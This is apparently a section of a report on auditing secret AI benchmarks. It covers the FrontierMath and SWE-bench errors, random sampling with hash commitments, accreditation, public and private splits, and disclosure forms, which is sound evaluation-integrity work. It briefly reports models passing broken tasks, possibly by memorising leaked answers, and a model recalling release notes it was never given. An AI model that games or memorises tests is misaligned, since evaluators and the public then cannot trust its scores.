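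A better check is to place test questions among ordinary requests to the public model. To keep the questions secret, the public service must run in an enclave that the developer can't read, and the evaluator must use ordinary accounts so that the developer can't single out its traffic. Even then, a question about making a nerve agent will look like either a test or a criminal request.

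## Checking the quality of a test that few may read

Limiting who can read a test also limits who can find its mistakes. Some of the evaluator's 1,000 questions may have a wrong reference answer, and others may be ambiguous or have marking rules that reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. A developer whose model loses marks this way on a public test can point to the question and ask for a correction, but in a double-blind evaluation the developer may see only the score.

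If the marking rejects correct answers on a share f of the questions, a model with true accuracy a will score about (1 − f)a. With f at 5%, a model that should get 62% gets 58.9%. The ranking of models might not change, since they all lose marks on the same questions. But if a government treats any model above 60% as dangerous, this one would pass as safe. Other faults raise scores, such as a marking program that checks only part of an answer or a question whose answer is easy to guess.

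### The errors in FrontierMath

Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, nearly all of which are private. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It thought most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. A month later it released a corrected version and listed the changes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

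| Part | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these errors "small but critical". All models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed much the same. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4. If every error in the original Tier 4 had blocked a correct answer, a model solving the problems properly could have scored at most 62%.

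The errors remained in the benchmark for about 19 months after its announcement. Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published an account of each correction, and its agreement with OpenAI limits what it can show outsiders, so they have to trust that the new answers are right. OpenAI had exclusive access to part of the benchmark, so it could dispute answers that its competitors couldn't see.

Publishing a few sample problems wasn't enough to get errors in them reported promptly. According to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a formula in the first public sample made no sense. Spotting this took five minutes, but the problem had been online for four months and apparently nobody had told its author. The problem's author fixed the formula but objected to calling the whole problem nonsense, since models seemed to understand the intended question.

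### Two public tests with similar faults

Public tests can be just as faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks drawn from real bug fixes and uses automatic tests to grade each solution. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older set and removed the faulty ones.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), which is 16% of the full set. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the instructions. Another task described one bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

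The true share could be higher than 16%, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Auditing tasks that a model often fails is an efficient way to find tests that reject good solutions, but it misses tests that accept bad ones.

OpenAI then recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision, and this review identified 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation.

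The best pass rate on those 731 tasks was 80.3%. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and the model may have memorised the answers to others. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them it recalled, in its reasoning, release notes that mentioned a parameter missing from the instructions. To check for leaks, an evaluator could plant a few questions with arbitrary answers in a secret test. A model that got several right would probably have seen the test.

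Secrecy didn't cause FrontierMath's errors, since these public sets had comparable ones. Publication does let outsiders check the work of whoever audits a test, which matters because OpenAI has an interest in finding fault with tests that its models fail. A commenter on the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports auditing all of SWE-bench Pro and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter told the maintainers but got no reply.

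### What a random sample can reveal

An evaluator can let outsiders check a secret test by showing them a random sample of its questions. If a share f of the questions is faulty, a sample of κ questions contains no faulty ones with probability about (1 − f)^κ. If 5% are faulty and the sample has 60 questions, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the sample contains at least one faulty question about 95% of the time.

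| Share of faulty questions | Chance that 60 questions include one | Chance that 100 questions include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 70% | 87% |
| 5% | 95% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

A sample of 60 questions with no faults is good evidence that fewer than about 5% of the questions are faulty, but the evaluator's 1,000-question test could still contain 40 bad ones. To rule out a 1% fault rate with the same confidence, an inspector would have to read about 260 questions.

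The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every fault. If they notice only half, the chance of finding at least one in the sample of 60 falls from 95% to 78%. Missed faults are a realistic concern, since three experts had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified. Errors as common as FrontierMath's would still be hard to miss, because six randomly chosen problems from the original set would have included a faulty one 96% of the time.

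Publishing the 60 questions lets anyone inspect them, but the evaluator then has to remove them from the test. If only an inspector bound by a confidentiality agreement sees them, they can stay in use. In both cases someone other than the evaluator has to choose the sample, because otherwise the evaluator could show only its best questions.

### Keeping the evaluator honest about the sample

In their TRUCE paper, Rajore and colleagues describe how an auditor can sample a hidden dataset even when its owner might cheat. If the owner is honest, the auditor simply sends random question numbers and receives those questions. A dishonest owner could wait for the numbers and then write good questions to fit them. Rajore and colleagues prevent this with a separate commitment for each question:

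1. The evaluator commits to each of its 1,000 questions and answers, for instance with 1,000 salted hashes, and gives the commitments to the auditor.
2. The auditor picks 60 numbers at random.
3. The evaluator opens those 60 commitments by revealing the questions, the answers and the random characters added before hashing.
4. The auditor checks them against the commitments and then reviews their quality.

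One hash of the whole file wouldn't work here, because the auditor would need the whole file to check it.

The evaluator could still show the auditor a good test and run a bad one. To rule this out, the evaluator gives the developer the same commitments. In an enclave, the software checks that the uploaded questions match the commitments before running the model. With multi-party computation, the evaluator needs a zero-knowledge proof of this match, which takes much more work.

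Rajore and colleagues also suggest running the audit as a computation on the secret data. An auditor could load an openly available model into the enclave, have it answer every question, and release only the number of disagreements with the reference answers. This would allow an AI-assisted review without sending the questions to a commercial API, where they might leak. Many disagreements could mean that the questions are hard rather than flawed, so someone would still have to read some of them.

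These methods check questions one at a time. A test of 1,000 flawless questions can still leave out half the subject or cover the same point 50 times, so the auditor also needs to know what the test is supposed to cover. Rajore and colleagues accept that their audits may miss some problems.

### Finding faults without reading the questions

Statistics can help an inspector decide which questions to read. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that one overall score sums up a model's ability. Better models should then do better on each question, so a question that strong models miss and weak ones get right is suspicious. Across nine well-known benchmarks, experts found problems in up to 84% of the questions flagged this way.

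The calculation suits a secret test because it needs only a table showing which questions each model got right, and the evaluator can share that table without the questions. But the table has to cover many models, and a new test may have been run on only two or three.

It can also miss faults. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tried other statistical signals, based on the probabilities models give to each option, on 373 questions that experts had already checked. The signals caught between two and four of the nine known faults. Nine is too few for a precise estimate, but an evaluator shouldn't certify a test just because its statistics look normal.

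### Inspection by an accredited body

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a long-term scheme in which an accreditation body approves evaluators that meet a quality threshold. They see an early form of it in the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

Accreditation could confirm that an evaluator employs qualified specialists, has its questions reviewed and handles complaints, but it wouldn't reveal wrong answers to individual questions. Epoch AI used expert mathematicians who vetted each other's work, and it would probably have met any reasonable accreditation standard before the errors came to light. Accreditation would be more useful if it required evaluators to submit each new test for random inspection, with the commitments described above.

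The inspector's independence matters too. Truong and colleagues' paper on private benchmarks contrasts two organisations that keep test data secret. NIST has tested face-recognition software on sequestered data for many years, publishes its protocols and error analyses, and has no product to sell. Scale AI runs private leaderboards but also supplies training data to developers, so its clients' training data may resemble its tests. An inspector of chemistry questions would need to understand chemistry and work for neither a developer nor the evaluator, and in some fields few such people exist.

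### Opening the test after its retirement

Once the evaluator has retired a test under the rules agreed beforehand, it can publish the questions. Readers can then check the file against the original hash, look for errors and, if the evaluator kept the models' answers, recalculate old scores. By then, however, a company or government may already have acted on a wrong score. Dangerous questions have to stay secret even after retirement, so publication helps least with the tests that have the most serious consequences.

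The delay can be short if the evaluator writes new questions often. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch AI doubted whether FrontierMath's privacy was worth the effort of explaining results that nobody could see. They suggested collecting perhaps 30 new problems a month, testing all the models immediately and then publishing the problems. With 30 problems, chance typically moves a score of 60% by about nine points. Pooling a year of problems would reduce this to under three points, but the models would have changed over that year.

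### Public and private halves

An evaluator can also publish half the questions and keep the rest private. If it divides them at random, the faults found in the public half indicate how many to expect in the private half. For example, if readers find faults in 8% of 500 public questions, the private half probably has a fault rate between about 5% and 11%.

Comparing scores on the two halves, described earlier as a way to look for leaks, also tests how well the halves match. The two parts of *GIM* matched closely. The results of *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how models use software tools with 500 public and 500 private tasks, are harder to interpret. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher, Anthropic's 4.8 and open-source models 3.8.

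Since nearly every model did better on the public half, that half may be easier. OpenAI's models could have a larger gap because they were exposed to the public tasks, or because they are better at some kind of task that is more common there. The paper treats the gap as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal test with 500 secret questions and 672 in reserve, claims that a model scoring far higher on the public part "has seen" it. The *MCP-Atlas* results suggest that this claim is too confident.

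Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Comparing scores on the two groups could show whether access had helped OpenAI, but with so few problems, a gap of 20 percentage points could easily be chance.

### Generating new questions for every test

Truong and colleagues recommend changing private questions regularly. They also describe benchmarks that generate new questions from templates each time. A template might ask for the yield of a chemical reaction, with different quantities for each model. Leaked questions are then little help to a developer, although it can still train its model on the template.

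Generating questions from templates moves the quality problem from the questions to the program that writes them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined suspicious questions by hand and found that the most common faults came from how benchmark makers had automatically constructed or checked them. It also found that errors in older benchmarks reappeared in newer ones built from them, sometimes in many generated variants. One faulty template could spoil hundreds of questions. But inspectors could check 50 templates much more thoroughly than 1,000 separate questions, and then test a random sample of each template's output.

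Some problems don't need hidden answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a test of 68 unsolved math problems, which are public because nobody has a solution to leak. Models write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But someone has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. AI translated 18 of them, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain. Like P4Bench, this test works only because a computer can check the answers.

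### The case for open evaluations

Some people argue that evaluators should work in the open so that the public can judge the quality of their tests. Truong and colleagues summarise the strongest version of this argument, which is that any hidden part of a test may introduce bias and favour whoever has privileged access. FrontierMath is a good example of the danger of privileged access. Supporters of openness say evaluators should deal with contamination by continually adding new questions.

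Bucknall and colleagues find the argument for openness compelling, but reply that evaluations can be partly open. Besides accreditation, they propose deciding how open each evaluation should be by how much privacy it needs. A test involving national security could stay private, while less sensitive tests could be more open.

The proposal works well for methods and results, which evaluators can often publish safely. It works less well for questions, because even questions on harmless subjects can leak into training data, as GSM8K's school arithmetic problems did for many models. It would also leave weapons tests with the least outside scrutiny, even though an error there could do the most damage. For those tests, inspectors with security clearance could examine a committed sample and publish only the number and type of faults.

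### Developers as helpers and critics

Developers who know how a test works may help evaluators draw out more of a model's capabilities, but Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access would bring much of the same benefit.

An early FrontierMath result gives some support to both sides. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of the problems, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI's lead mathematician commented under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI's version reasoned for far longer than the public version could. OpenAI could therefore get much more out of the model than an outside evaluator could. But this advantage didn't depend on reading the questions, and OpenAI could have given Epoch AI the same settings. The comparison is imperfect because the two may have used different sets of problems.

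The reply is weaker when the error is in the test. More access to the model doesn't help an evaluator who believes a wrong answer is right. Developers are good at finding such errors because they study their models' failures closely, but they can't find them without seeing the questions.

The evaluator could let the developer appeal to a referee who can read the test. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions have answer keys that mark correct answers wrong, and the model loses marks on 400 questions, including all 50. A random 60 of those 400 would include seven or eight faulty questions on average, compared with three in a random 60 from the whole test. The referee should also check some answers that earned marks, since the developer has no reason to complain about those. If the referee finds errors, the evaluator should apply the corrections to every model it has tested.

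### What a report on a secret test should disclose

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) offers a disclosure form for published scores. It divides contamination into at least five types and argues that a private test set deals with only one of them. None of the documents it examined addressed all five, and only 13% stated how much effort or computation went into getting the best answers from the model. The form needs work, since two outside coders who used it on the same documents often disagreed, mainly about which questions applied. It sensibly accepts "unknown" as an answer, because an evaluator that has to fill every box may guess.

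The table proposes what a report should contain when readers can't see the test.

| Disclosure | What outsiders can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Subject, question formats, number of questions and evidence that the test measures what it claims | Whether the score supports the conclusion |
| Hash of the test and the date of its publication | Whether the evaluator changed questions afterwards |
| Who paid for the test, who owns it and who can read the questions or answers | Conflicts of interest and privileged access |
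| Number of questions an outsider inspected, how the outsider chose them, and the faults found | The likely share of bad questions |
| Number of questions corrected or removed, with old and new scores | How much errors affected earlier results |
| Reasoning limits, tools and number of attempts | Whether the model had a fair chance to show its abilities |
| Number of model variants and earlier runs | How far luck or feedback may have raised the score |
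| Margin of error, and scores on any public half | Whether a difference between models is meaningful |
| Developer's objections and the referee's decision | Whether anyone disputes the marking |

Most of this reveals nothing about individual questions. Epoch AI already publishes its full FrontierMath instructions, including the limit of a million tokens per problem and the point at which the model must submit an answer. The evaluator should describe faults by type, such as "wrong reference answer" or "ambiguous wording", because a detailed description could reveal the question. For a test of dangerous abilities, the evaluator may also have to withhold the subject breakdown, and should then state in the report who has seen it.
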